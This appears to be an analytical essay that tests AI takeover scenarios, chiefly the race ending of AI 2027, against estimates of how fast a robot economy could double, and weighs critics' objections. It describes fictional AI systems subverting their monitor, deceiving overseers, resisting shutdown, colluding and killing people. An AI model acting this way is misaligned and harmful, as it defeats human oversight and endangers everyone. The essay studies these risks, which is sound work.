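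A system that did not try to keep itself running could skip the preparation, but its attack would probably be shorter. Once its computers had stopped, it could no longer undo repairs or break into systems again, and engineers could switch the power back on by hand at undamaged substations, as crews did in Ukraine. Restarting a whole continent's grid from nothing would still be slow, and some cities might run out of water first. The number of deaths would depend mainly on how much equipment the attack had physically destroyed, and none of the tests or incidents of 2026 showed how much that would be.

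## How fast a robot economy could grow

An AI system that intended to outlast people would first have to replace the miners, drivers, electricians and factory workers who keep its computers running. That would take an enormous number of robots, and very few exist. As long as people build the robots, production can grow only as fast as people open and staff new factories. If robots build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations they need, the whole stock multiplies, so many estimates of displacement depend on how long that stock takes to double.

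### Three stages

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, calls this kind of growth an *industrial explosion*. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by its researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides it into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human manual workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the factories copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology. In the third, nanotechnology produces machines that double in number in days or weeks.

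The tenfold gain has the weakest support. It relies partly on the gap between average workers and the best ones, which good instructions might close. A reader's comment on *The Industrial Explosion* quotes David Manheim's view that the gain could be even larger, because the best workers may be many times better than the average. But better instructions don't increase the capacity of a blast furnace or a power station. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, modelled a fully automated American economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* (2026). In his fastest case, robots do all the work around the clock and new equipment is ready immediately, yet energy output takes almost five years to grow eightfold. Binder kept technology fixed, so a tenfold gain within a few years would require AI to find much better production methods very quickly.

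For the nanotechnology stage, Davidson and Hadshar relied on how fast living things reproduce and on experience curves, which track how costs fall as manufacturers make more of a product. Experience curves can help predict the price of next year's solar panels, but they can't show that anyone will build a microscopic machine that copies itself, a point Drexler and his critics already disputed. Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill also discussed the case for weekly doubling in a Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*

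### Car factories, insects and algae

*AI 2027* also uses living things as reference points. Plants and insects can double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. Its slower reference points include the human economy, which doubles about every twenty years, and a car factory, which produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

A rough calculation supports the claim that a car factory makes its own weight in cars within a year. A typical plant makes about 0.1 vehicles a year per square foot of floor (Denain and Rivière, 2026, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*). At 1.5 tonnes per car, that is about 1.6 tonnes a year per square metre. A concrete floor 25 centimetres thick weighs about 0.6 tonnes per square metre, so the claim holds unless the walls, roof and machinery add more than another tonne. But this doesn't show that car factories could reproduce themselves that quickly. They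 assemble parts made by steelworks, chip plants and hundreds of suppliers, all of which would have to double as well.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors also imagined that a robot economy might one day resemble an indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. The oceans have an area of about 3.6 × 10^14 square metres, or 3.6 × 10^26 square micrometres. Starting from one cell that covers a single square micrometre, the algae would need

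log2(3.6 × 10^26) ≈ 88 doublings

or 44 days at two doublings a day. Two months is therefore a slightly cautious figure, if light and nutrients never run short.

In a real ocean, plankton can already double in about a day under good conditions, but their total stays roughly steady because animals eat them and much of the surface water lacks nitrogen, phosphorus or iron. Animals would not limit an indigestible alga, but it would still run short of these nutrients. Like Freitas's replicators, it would also have to travel. At one metre per second, which is fast for an ocean current, a cell would take about 230 days to drift 20,000 kilometres.

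Binder raised the more basic problem in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026) that the fastest algae, which double every couple of hours, can't generate electricity, hold up a large structure or carry energy over long distances. In *AI 2027*, other organisms turn the algae into useful products for floating factories. The factories might then be the slowest part to double, and the growth rate of algae doesn't show how fast a factory could double.

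Living things show that rapid copying is physically possible, but their growth rates don't give a doubling time for mines, steelworks and chip plants. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar thought they were treating biology as an upper limit on machine growth, and fairly objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design.

### The evidence for one doubling a year

The best evidence about those industries comes from government statistics. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables record the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), Binder combined the American tables for 398 industries. He calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if robots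 and computers replaced all human labour and the economy reinvested everything it produced.

If output grows continuously at a rate g per year, the doubling time is

T = ln 2 ÷ g ≈ 0.693 ÷ g

Binder's results depend on how many hours a week the factories run, how long they take to build and how much people consume.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present working hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
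| Emergency working hours | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Emergency hours, with building delays and costlier mining | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Today's economy grows much more slowly than a robot economy could because new factories need workers, who can't be manufactured. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimated that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. The whole economy would take much longer to double because it would also need more steelworks, power stations and roads.

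If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumed, the economy would still double in a little over two years at present working hours. He is less sure that growth would be fast if he has underestimated the cost of computing by much more than that. His figure depends on how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, and plausible estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. Replying to a reader, he accepted that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expected them to fall.

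These calculations assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries. America makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery, so its first doubling would be slower. In Part 2, Binder modeled this transition on the condition that nobody's standard of living falls. If half of all output went into investment and new equipment took six months to come into use, energy production would double in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3.

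Starting small would add little time. In a simpler model, Binder supposed that investors put part of the economy's output into a separate, fully automated sector. The sector would match the rest of the economy in about five years if they invested 13 per cent of output each year, and in about twelve if they invested only 0.1 per cent. An AI system that secretly controlled a few companies might therefore be only several years behind one with a government's support, provided that nobody stopped it and its companies could buy what they needed.

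### Building time

The time needed to build factories limits how fast a robot economy could grow. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build and began trial production about eight months after groundbreaking, but most projects take longer.

| What has to be built | Usual time today |
|---|---|
| Robot or car factory in China | 6 to 12 months |
| Robot or car factory in a Western country | 2 years or more |
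| Large solar farm | 1 to 2 years |
| Chip factory | 2 to 4 years |
| Gas-fired power station | 2 to 4 years |
| Nuclear power station | 5 to 10 years, sometimes more |
| Mine, from discovery to first ore | 15 years or more |

An automated economy could shorten many of these times. Exploration, permits and finance account for most of the wait for a mine, and robot crews could work through the night. Binder thought robot crews might build ordinary industrial buildings in three to six months. But if doubling every three months requires new factories, and each takes six months to build, there must be several times as many factories under construction as working ones. The working factories would have to supply materials for all of them at once.

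### Metals, energy and heat

Copper shows how much faster mines would have to work. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of it in all of history, and nearly all of that is still in use. Doubling the world's machines and buildings without changing their designs would therefore take roughly another 800 million tonnes. Mines produce 23 million tonnes a year, so

800 million ÷ 23 million ≈ 35 years

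Doubling the stock in a single year would require producing copper 35 times as fast as today. A second doubling would need 1,600 million tonnes, but known reserves are only 980 million.

Poorer ores would also need more equipment. The average copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. Binder estimates that an economy five times the present size would mine ore containing 0.25 per cent and need twice as much equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

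Binder argues that aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Aluminium is plentiful, and a wire of the same thickness conducts 61 per cent as well as copper at a third of the weight. Mining also makes up only about 1 per cent of economic output, so even a large rise in its cost would hardly slow growth. These are good answers to the worry that metals will run out or become too expensive, but they don't show how quickly new mines could open, because his model includes no separate construction delay for mines.

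Energy is a tighter limit. Oil reserves would be largely gone by the time the economy had grown fourfold, and burning enough coal to replace the oil would badly disrupt the climate. Binder calculates that with today's solar panels, the fastest possible growth rate falls to 0.48 a year, a doubling time of about 17 months. A new solar power system takes 1.6 years to produce as much electricity as its construction uses, including what its suppliers use.

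Better technology could shorten that time considerably. Binder designed a solar system with panels about as thin as the plastic sheeting farmers lay on fields, built to last one year instead of 25. In about ten days, the system would generate the energy needed to make it, including its batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. After accounting for factories and delays, he calculated that the energy supply could double every 16 days at best. This figure covers only energy, and Binder thought vehicles, robots and chips might take longer to double. It also depends on parts unproven in long use, including a battery catalyst that researchers have run for only hundreds of hours.

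A solar economy on Earth would eventually run out of land. The world uses about 18 terawatts (trillion watts) of power, and Binder's panels would supply about 6,000 if they covered all the land. Growing from 18 to 6,000 terawatts would take a little over eight doublings, or about eight years at one doubling a year. Nuclear power would need less land, but Freitas's 4°C heat limit would stop its growth after about nine doublings.

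### When there could be a billion robots

Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production had been doubling every six months. If that trend continued, factories would make about 64,000 in 2026, bringing the two-year total to about 80,000.

A billion robots would be a reasonable threshold for replacing human labour. Binder assumes a robot can do the work of about four full-time employees because it doesn't need to sleep, so a billion robots could do the work of four billion people, more than the world's current workforce. At about one kilowatt each, they would use a terawatt of electricity, between a quarter and a third of what the world now generates.

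With 80,000 robots at the end of 2026, a billion requires

log2(1,000,000,000 ÷ 80,000) ≈ 13.6 doublings

That takes 13.6 years if the doubling time is one year, and 3.4 years if it is three months. The table also covers starting with only the robots made in 2025, and starting with a much larger stock in 2030.

| Robots at the start | A billion at one-year doubling | A billion at three-month doubling |
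|---|---|---|
| 16,000 at the end of 2025 | Late 2041 | Late 2029 |
| 80,000 at the end of 2026 | Summer 2040 | Spring 2030 |
| 10 million at the end of 2030 | Summer 2037 | Summer 2032 |

The dates in the first two rows assume that robots start multiplying immediately, which today's robots can't do. Denain and Rivière note that most humanoids do little useful work and that customers mainly buy them for research or publicity. The third row assumes a more realistic start. If useful robots caused a rush of demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière thought it plausible that factories run by ordinary people would be making 5 to 10 million robots a year by the end of 2030. Robots could then take over the work, starting from a much larger base.

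Past emergencies suggest that a doubling time of three months would be extraordinary. During the Second World War, American tank production grew as much as 4.5-fold a year, which means it doubled in under six months, and fighter production doubled in about eight months. Factories grew this fast by drawing steel, machine tools and workers from the rest of the economy. A robot industry could do the same while it was small, but an entire economy growing at that rate would have no other sector to draw on.

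### Parts that robots can't make

The component closest to limiting robot production is the precision gearbox in a robot's joints. It lets a small motor lift a heavy limb, and a humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's current output of these gearboxes would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to humanoids.

If robots could make everything except these gearboxes, and people kept making the gearboxes at today's rate, the number of robots would rise by at most 500,000 a year, however fast the rest of the economy could double. Reaching a billion robots would take 2,000 years, or 67 years if people made thirty times as many gearboxes. One part that robots can't make is therefore enough to turn exponential growth into a steady annual increase.

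Gearboxes probably won't be the bottleneck. Manufacturers make them to within micrometres, but they don't need the extremely clean rooms that chip factories do, and Chinese companies are already expanding production. Advanced chips are more likely to be the bottleneck. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them, and it depends on highly specialised suppliers. Some of those suppliers' knowledge is tacit, so copying their equipment might not be enough.

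When readers of Binder's Part 1 questioned him on this point, he replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that the economy could make up for slow construction by starting more chip factories. One reader doubted that extra money could speed up such a complicated industry so much. Another suggested using older kinds of chip, which are easier to make in quantity. Binder acknowledged that a bottleneck within a larger industry might not show up in his tables. The doubt about extra money seems justified for the first few doublings, when buyers with most of the world's money would be competing for machines from the same few suppliers.

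### Objections from economists

In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth in Asterisk, the economist Matt Clancy pointed out that no transformative technology since the Industrial Revolution has caused explosive growth. He accepted that there was some chance of it, since a few countries have grown by more than 10 per cent a year while catching up with richer ones. Binder replies that earlier machines still needed workers. He thinks economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a prediction about technology. If he is right, the historical record is good evidence about partial automation but much weaker evidence about an economy that can manufacture its own workforce.

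Other critics expect automation to remain partial. Readers of *The Industrial Explosion* cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which implies that the steps nobody can speed up eventually limit how fast the whole job gets done. Binder replied that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers, because people whose work was automated could move to the remaining tasks. However, twentyfold growth is only 4.3 doublings, or a little over four years at one doubling a year. The reply also assumes that displaced workers can do whatever tasks remain, and it doesn't address steps that need time instead of workers, such as waiting for concrete to set.

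A reader of Part 1 asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Another replied that a factory owner on an alien planet could keep building factories whether or not the native animals wanted the products. That answer is strong if machines already pursue their own goals, because such machines need no customers. While people are still in charge, growth would need another motive, and the same reader suggested that it might come from rival countries racing to build weapons. Binder similarly notes that if output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival.

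Governments could also refuse to allow such growth. Binder doubts that they would all refuse, because any country that accepted the robots would soon be much richer than the others. He may underestimate how much control the makers of advanced chips would have, since a country can't easily build a robot workforce without computers to run it. A Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is.

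A machine takeover that depended on this kind of growth would need people's cooperation for years, because nobody can hide thousands of mines, factories and solar farms. Until the machines could defend these sites, a government could cut off their supplies or send soldiers to close them.

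## AI 2027: a dated story that ends in mid-2030

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. The story gives a date for each event, and its machines get people's cooperation by seeming trustworthy. It splits into two endings in October 2027. People stay in control in the "slowdown" ending, while in the "race" ending machines kill everyone in mid-2030.

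AI 2027 was drafted a few months of the story at a time until it reached an ending, then thrown away and started again. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The race ending was written first, based on what seemed most plausible to the writers. The year 2030 comes from many guesses about how long each step would take, not from a formula, so a critic has to test the steps one at a time.

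### The timetable

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI models to help build the next. Its main rival is DeepCent, a Chinese company a few months behind. In autumn 2027 OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4, the model the project depends on, is working against them. Somebody leaks their memo about this to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using the model.

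| Date in the race ending | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 completes a successor, Agent-5, that secretly serves Agent-4 |
| December 2027 | Agent-5, a superintelligence, advises leading politicians and generals |
| 2028 | America and China set up special economic zones for robot factories |
| End of 2028 | The zones make a million robots a month |
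| 2029 | A jointly designed system, Consensus-1, replaces the American and Chinese AIs |
| Early 2030 | Robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean |
| The next three months | Consensus-1 builds around people, on prairies and icecaps |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills most people with biological weapons, and drones kill the rest |

The biological weapons spread unnoticed until they have infected almost everyone. Once Consensus-1 triggers them, most people die within hours. The preparation time, counted from December 2027, is about two and a half years.

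Those hours cover only the deaths of most people. The drones still have to find survivors in bunkers and submarines, and "AI 2027" doesn't estimate how long that takes. It puts the release of the weapons in mid-2030 as well, but doesn't give the length of time the infection spreads before the trigger. RAND's researchers could not determine whether a disease could reach everyone, even with help.

Displacement comes much earlier than the deaths. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Most people in the story are admiring new apps and a booming economy at the time.

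People approve nearly all the preparation. The American president turns down a Chinese offer of a pause. Generals agree to take humans out of the loop, governments waive regulations in the zones, and investors supply trillions of dollars. Displaced workers take well-paid jobs building factories under Agent-5's instructions. Agent-5 obtains this consent by deception. It has subverted the system that monitors it, and it arranges the evidence the committee sees.

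AI 2027 doesn't rely on superhuman persuasion to explain these approvals. It says the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already believe the system is safe and are worried about China, voters and jobs. But for the machines to succeed, people must grant every approval, and they could refuse any of them.

### What the machines want and why they wait

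Agent-4 doesn't act out of hatred but from drives to complete tasks, learn and gain power, which it developed because its training rewarded them. Its instructions to be honest and harmless stopped guiding its behavior. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, since this happens all the time in their work. But the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence, as companies do, because that helps with everything else it wants. Agent-4 can't decide which of its many drives are its real goals, so it builds Agent-5 around one aim, making the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later.

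In December 2027, Agent-5 might already be able to seize power openly, but people could probably still switch it off. It prefers to gain influence within the existing political system. By late 2029, Consensus-1 could easily defeat everyone, but it waits because more power makes success more certain.

The 2029 deal removes one danger of waiting, that a rival will act first. The American and Chinese systems have different goals, but both aim to avoid fighting each other, so they design Consensus-1 to pursue a compromise between those goals. Officials in both countries think the compromise is between America and China, and they supervise as Consensus-1 gradually replaces the older systems. If one side broke the agreement when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight 30 per cent of its own computers as well as all of the other side's. AI 2027 acknowledges that nobody could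 build such a system today, but expects it to be easy for anyone who knows how to choose a superintelligence's goals.

The wait ends when the robot economy has filled all the space except the places where people live, and Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way. If the robot economy grew more slowly, their deaths would come later.

This motive is weaker than the reasons for waiting. By 2035 the machines have launched trillions of tonnes of planetary material into space. They also keep scans of their victims' brains and engineer human-like creatures to view their work and approve of it. A system about to have so much room in space could leave people a continent and lose little. It would kill them only if it placed almost no value on living people and cared about even a small delay.

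### How fast the robots would have to multiply

A million robots a month is a high starting point. If factories kept doubling their output of humanoids every six months, as they did up to 2025, they would make about 160,000 a month at the end of 2028 and a million a month in spring 2030. But in the story, superintelligences convert existing factories to make many kinds of robots, not only humanoids, much as America converted its car factories during the Second World War.

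The target of twelve million robots a year, at 70 kilograms each, would weigh less than 1 per cent as much as the cars the world makes annually. The converted factories would have enough steel and floor space, but if the robots were all humanoids, building them would take about 24 times the world's present output of precision gearboxes.

Suppose the zones do reach a million robots a month at the end of 2028, and that production then doubles every T months. The number of robots they make in the next t months, in millions, is

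(T ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

Mid-2030 is 18 months away. With a doubling time of one year, the total is

(12 ÷ 0.693) × (2^1.5 − 1) ≈ 32 million

and with a doubling time of three months it is

(3 ÷ 0.693) × (2^6 − 1) ≈ 270 million

Kokotajlo and his co-authors give a doubling time of about a year for zones that had to supply themselves, and less for zones that trade with the ordinary economy. They also write that economic growth in the story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32 times. This would shorten their 20-year doubling time for today's economy to seven and a half months. At that rate the zones would make about 46 million robots by mid-2030. If each did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, they could replace about 185 million workers, somewhat more than the number of people employed in the United States.

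That workforce is large, but even 270 million robots spread over a tenth of the ocean's surface would average only seven or eight per square kilometre.

Solar panels are a better test, because Consensus-1 covers the icecaps with panels and factories. The ice sheets of Antarctica and Greenland cover about 16 million square kilometres, and the world now makes roughly 3,000 square kilometres of panels a year. The table shows when panels could cover the ice if production were still at today's rate at the end of 2028 and grew steadily from then on.

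| Doubling time | Panels cover a tenth of the ice | Panels cover all of it |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Mid-2037 | Late 2040 |
| Seven and a half months | Autumn 2034 | Autumn 2036 |
| Three months | Summer 2031 | Mid-2032 |
| Five weeks | Early 2030 | Mid-2030 |

Covering all the ice by mid-2030 would require production to double about every five weeks. Covering only a tenth of it, or starting with ten times today's production, would lengthen the doubling time to about seven weeks. The ending of AI 2027 therefore requires growth roughly five to ten times faster than its own figures imply.

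AI 2027 does suggest that a robot economy might "eventually" double in a few weeks. If the machines developed manufacturing that fast during 2029, the mid-2030 date could be right. If they didn't, they would not run short of land, the story's reason for killing people, until the mid-2030s or later. AI 2027 may use "tiling" the icecaps loosely, since Antarctica loses its sunlight for the winter in the three months before mid-2030. A system with another reason to kill people could also do so before it ran out of land.

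### Defenders with advanced tools

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted the story's speed for the sake of argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) but criticised its ending. He objected that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, which doesn't fit the story's own forecast of cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters and sensors in people's buildings.

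Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the whole reply and answered it in comments, where other researchers joined in.

Buterin's most detailed argument is about disease. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. He guessed that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, and that tests telling people at once to stay at home could cut it threefold. A modest boost to the immune system would reduce it by another factor of 1.5. Together these give

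4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin estimated that transmission could be cut 10- to 20-fold and thought this would stop even measles. Without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to between 0.7 and 1, which just about supports his claim, but a tenfold cut would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and the disease would still spread. The tests would also have to recognise a disease designed to go unnoticed. Buterin proposes equipment that reads genetic material in the environment and raises an alarm at anything unfamiliar. If the equipment missed the disease, the cut would be only sixfold.

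He aimed to make an attack likely to fail at least partly, which might deter an AI system that already had a powerful position to lose. He didn't claim that people would win such a war cleanly.

These defences would work only if Consensus-1 didn't control every police force, couldn't hack the equipment and hadn't persuaded people that they didn't need it. Buterin is unsure about the first condition and more hopeful about the other two. He expects defenders to have the advantage in software in the long run, because developers can use AI to find and fix bugs before they release a program. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that acts in their interest and checks what they hear from other systems. He thinks that, within the story's few years, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and programmers to have this AI.

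Yudkowsky doubted that defences would come first. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged.

Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly rival to OpenBrain's AI could prepare the countermeasures in time. The race ending has no such rival, because nobody has learned how to make AI loyal to anyone, and he imagines that OpenBrain and DeepCent have bought up or crushed their competitors. Only the AIs planning the attack are capable of designing the defences, and they could fund many useful safety projects while neglecting the few that would stop them.

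Tom Davidson of Forethought suggested that OpenBrain could check whether its AI was holding back by asking it for the 50 most promising defences and having human experts make their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that outsiders could already list reforms that OpenAI ought to make to limit its own power, and that few people treat its failure to make them as proof of bad intentions. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought the comparison was unfair because a company has far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed for a company whose whole staff distrusted the AI, but he was imagining one where the leaders trusted it and only a few junior employees did not.

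Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about whether a friendly AI six months behind would lose. Kokotajlo feared it would, but Davidson thought the delay would be fine because building the physical equipment for a takeover takes years. Who is right depends partly on how fast the robot economies double. If both double once a year, the one six months behind will be 71 per cent as large as the leader. If they double every three months, it will be a quarter as large, and if they double every five weeks, about a thirty-seventh. The growth rate that could cover the icecaps by mid-2030 would therefore leave a late defender almost helpless, while the authors' stated rate would support Davidson's view.

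Several rival AIs might not protect people if all of them were misaligned. Finnveden expected such systems to combine against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one of them might expose the others in return for a reward, and that people could use courts and contracts to make the offer credible. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, objected that people could not enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, which would betray them once people were no longer useful to it. Davidson's idea is most plausible for a system that would be satisfied with a modest share of the world's resources, but Consensus-1 seeks all of them.

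Kokotajlo largely conceded the point about the speed of the killing. He thought real events would be much less clean than the story, which he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep short and simple, and he could imagine "a messy war" instead of a single strike. He still expected people to lose, because a country like France would have to defeat an army of robots from the world's two largest economies as well as protect its power grid from hackers. Such a war could last weeks or years, so even the story's first author offers little support for the idea that the killing would take only a few hours.

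Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story up to 2035, and predicted that he would have trouble explaining, for example, who would build the loyal AI systems and when. A reader, shanzson, took up the idea and argued in the Buterin-inspired *shanzson AI 2027 timeline* that people may be better at coordinating and defending themselves than they are in the original story.

### Haulage, materials and secrecy

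Buterin questioned the scenario's account of the machines' weapons but not of their factories. Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, questioned both. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complained that writers spend tens of thousands of words on how a misaligned superintelligence could arise, but only two or three vague paragraphs on how it would kill everyone. This is a fair description of *AI 2027*, which covers the attack in a single paragraph.

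He argued that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time. Solar panels for the icecaps, for example, would have to be shipped in, because there is nothing on the ice to make them from. Ordinary panels weigh about 10 kilograms per square metre, so covering the ice would take some 160 billion tonnes. The world's merchant ships carry about 12 billion tonnes of cargo a year, so delivering the panels would take them 13 years. Panels like Binder's, as thin as plastic sheeting, might weigh a hundredth as much, and the same ships could deliver those in about seven weeks. Haulage could therefore delay the events in the story by a decade or hardly at all, depending on how good the machines' designs are.

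Kaveh's worry about materials is harder to answer. Lighter designs reduce the metal the machines need, but a new mine usually takes many years to open, and an economy that doubled every five weeks would need new mines almost continuously. But he exaggerates when he writes that such authors assume a superintelligence could copy global supply chains "overnight". In *AI 2027* the build-up takes about two years and starts with people's own factories, ports and power stations.

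He also thought that nobody could prepare a coordinated attack across the world without being caught. The machines in *AI 2027* make most of their preparations openly, building robots and factories with permission. They do have to hide the biological weapons, but by then Consensus-1 has captured governments and the media. His objection would be much stronger against a system that people didn't already trust. The hardest secret to keep comes earlier in the story, when Agent-4 tries to conceal its aims from the researchers who test it and fails, but the committee lets it carry on.

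Kaveh also objected to treating the physical world like a chessboard, where people can be sure the better player will win without knowing the moves. The AI researcher Abram Demski had made nearly that argument against Buterin, writing that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan humans could think of. Demski may be right about who would win, but his argument doesn't indicate how long winning would take. *AI 2027* also compares its task to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. It describes specific moves anyway, on the grounds that a vague claim that intelligence would find a way would be worth much less.

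### The authors' later forecasts

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction, and Kokotajlo later wished he had listened to a colleague who wanted to call the story "AI 2028". When it appeared, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match people at most mental work. Their medians, the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late, were somewhat later. They also thought the advances they describe in 2027 could plausibly come up to five times faster or slower. If those advances took five years instead of one, superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2031 and the story would end in mid-2034, even if later events took no longer than described.

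At the end of December 2025, the AI 2027 team published forecasts with later dates. According to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, their new model put fully autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, but gave no date for AI dominating humanity. Kokotajlo wrote that events were going somewhat slower than in the story.

Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gave earlier dates for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also forecast that AI would equal top experts at virtually all mental work about a year and a half sooner than before.

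One reason was new data from METR on the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. The two forecasters had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, and they now put it at 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He had thought that an AI would need to handle tasks that take people three years before it could replace a company's engineers, and he reduced this to one year. At one doubling every four months, that reduction moves his forecast about six months earlier. A sizeable part of his revision therefore comes from changing this requirement, which is harder to check than the measured trend.

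The same update puts the pace of real events at roughly 65 per cent of the pace in the story. If everything since April 2025 went at that speed, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 and the attack would come in spring 2033. This is only a rough guide, because the second half of the story depends on factories, and faster programming doesn't speed up some steps in building them, such as waiting for concrete to set.

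Progress could also slow before AI becomes superhuman. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander notes that limits on training data make it easier to improve AI within the human range than beyond it. In the story, moving beyond that range takes only months.

The group's next scenario starts from a situation similar to the one in *AI 2027*, but it is a recommendation, not a forecast of extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a "wish list" for the years up to 2040, in which America and China regulate AI together.

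By November 2026 the group's expectations were again close to the original story, at least for software. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reported that the group now expected AI to match an AI company's researchers sometime in 2027. He also quoted Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, who put the chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year at "maybe 20%". That estimate combines death, enslavement and the side effects of a major war, so it is not a new date for extinction.

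## How long machines would still need people

The machines in *AI 2027* kill people only after they have a robot economy that can run without humans. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra calls this condition *self-sufficient AI* and has tried to forecast when it will arrive. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines it as a population of AI systems that, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died.

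The date when machines first meet this definition is the earliest date for most kinds of human extinction, because machines that killed everyone sooner would lose the power and repairs they need, as RAND's team also recognised. This limit doesn't apply to a system that places no value on its own survival, or to outcomes other than extinction. For example, Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did some of the essential physical work.

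Self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on what AI systems can do. If people still ran every power station, an AI system that knew how to run one might have no robots in place to take over when the human operators died. Cotra expects the gap between what AI systems can do and what they are used for to last no more than a couple of years in the AI industry, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work. That is more plausible for AI companies than for mines and electricity networks, whose owners replace equipment over decades.

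### From the quartz mine to the repair robot

The machines would have to keep themselves running before they could multiply. Data centres, power grids and water systems depend on constant work by electricians, utility crews and technicians, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). If everyone died, robots would have to take over that work within days, before the emergency generators ran out of diesel.

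Chips also fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Roughly 220 of the faults were in the GPUs or their memory. If each had permanently disabled one GPU, the cluster would have lost about 9 per cent of its GPUs in a year and 60 per cent in ten years. Machines that had power and repair robots but no chip factory could therefore last for years while their hardware dwindled. Cotra expects that they could make their software more efficient and fit more copies on the same chips, so their numbers might even grow at first.

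To keep growing they would need new hardware, and therefore a long chain of industries.

| Stage | What machines would have to do without people |
|---|---|
| Quartz mine | Dig out quartz and separate the purest grades |
| Wafer plant | Turn quartz into pure silicon, grow crystals from it and slice them into wafers |
| Chip factory | Print circuits on the wafers, in hundreds of steps over about three months |
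| Data centre | Put up the building, install the chips, cool them and replace those that fail |
| Power station | Build it, keep it supplied and repair the lines after storms |
| Robot factory | Make robots for all of this work, including repairs to other robots |

Parts of the chip supply chain depend on very few sources. Wafer makers melt silicon in containers made of exceptionally pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. A hurricane stopped those mines in 2024. After a similar disaster, a machine economy would have to clear the roads and reconnect the power itself, or find another source of quartz.

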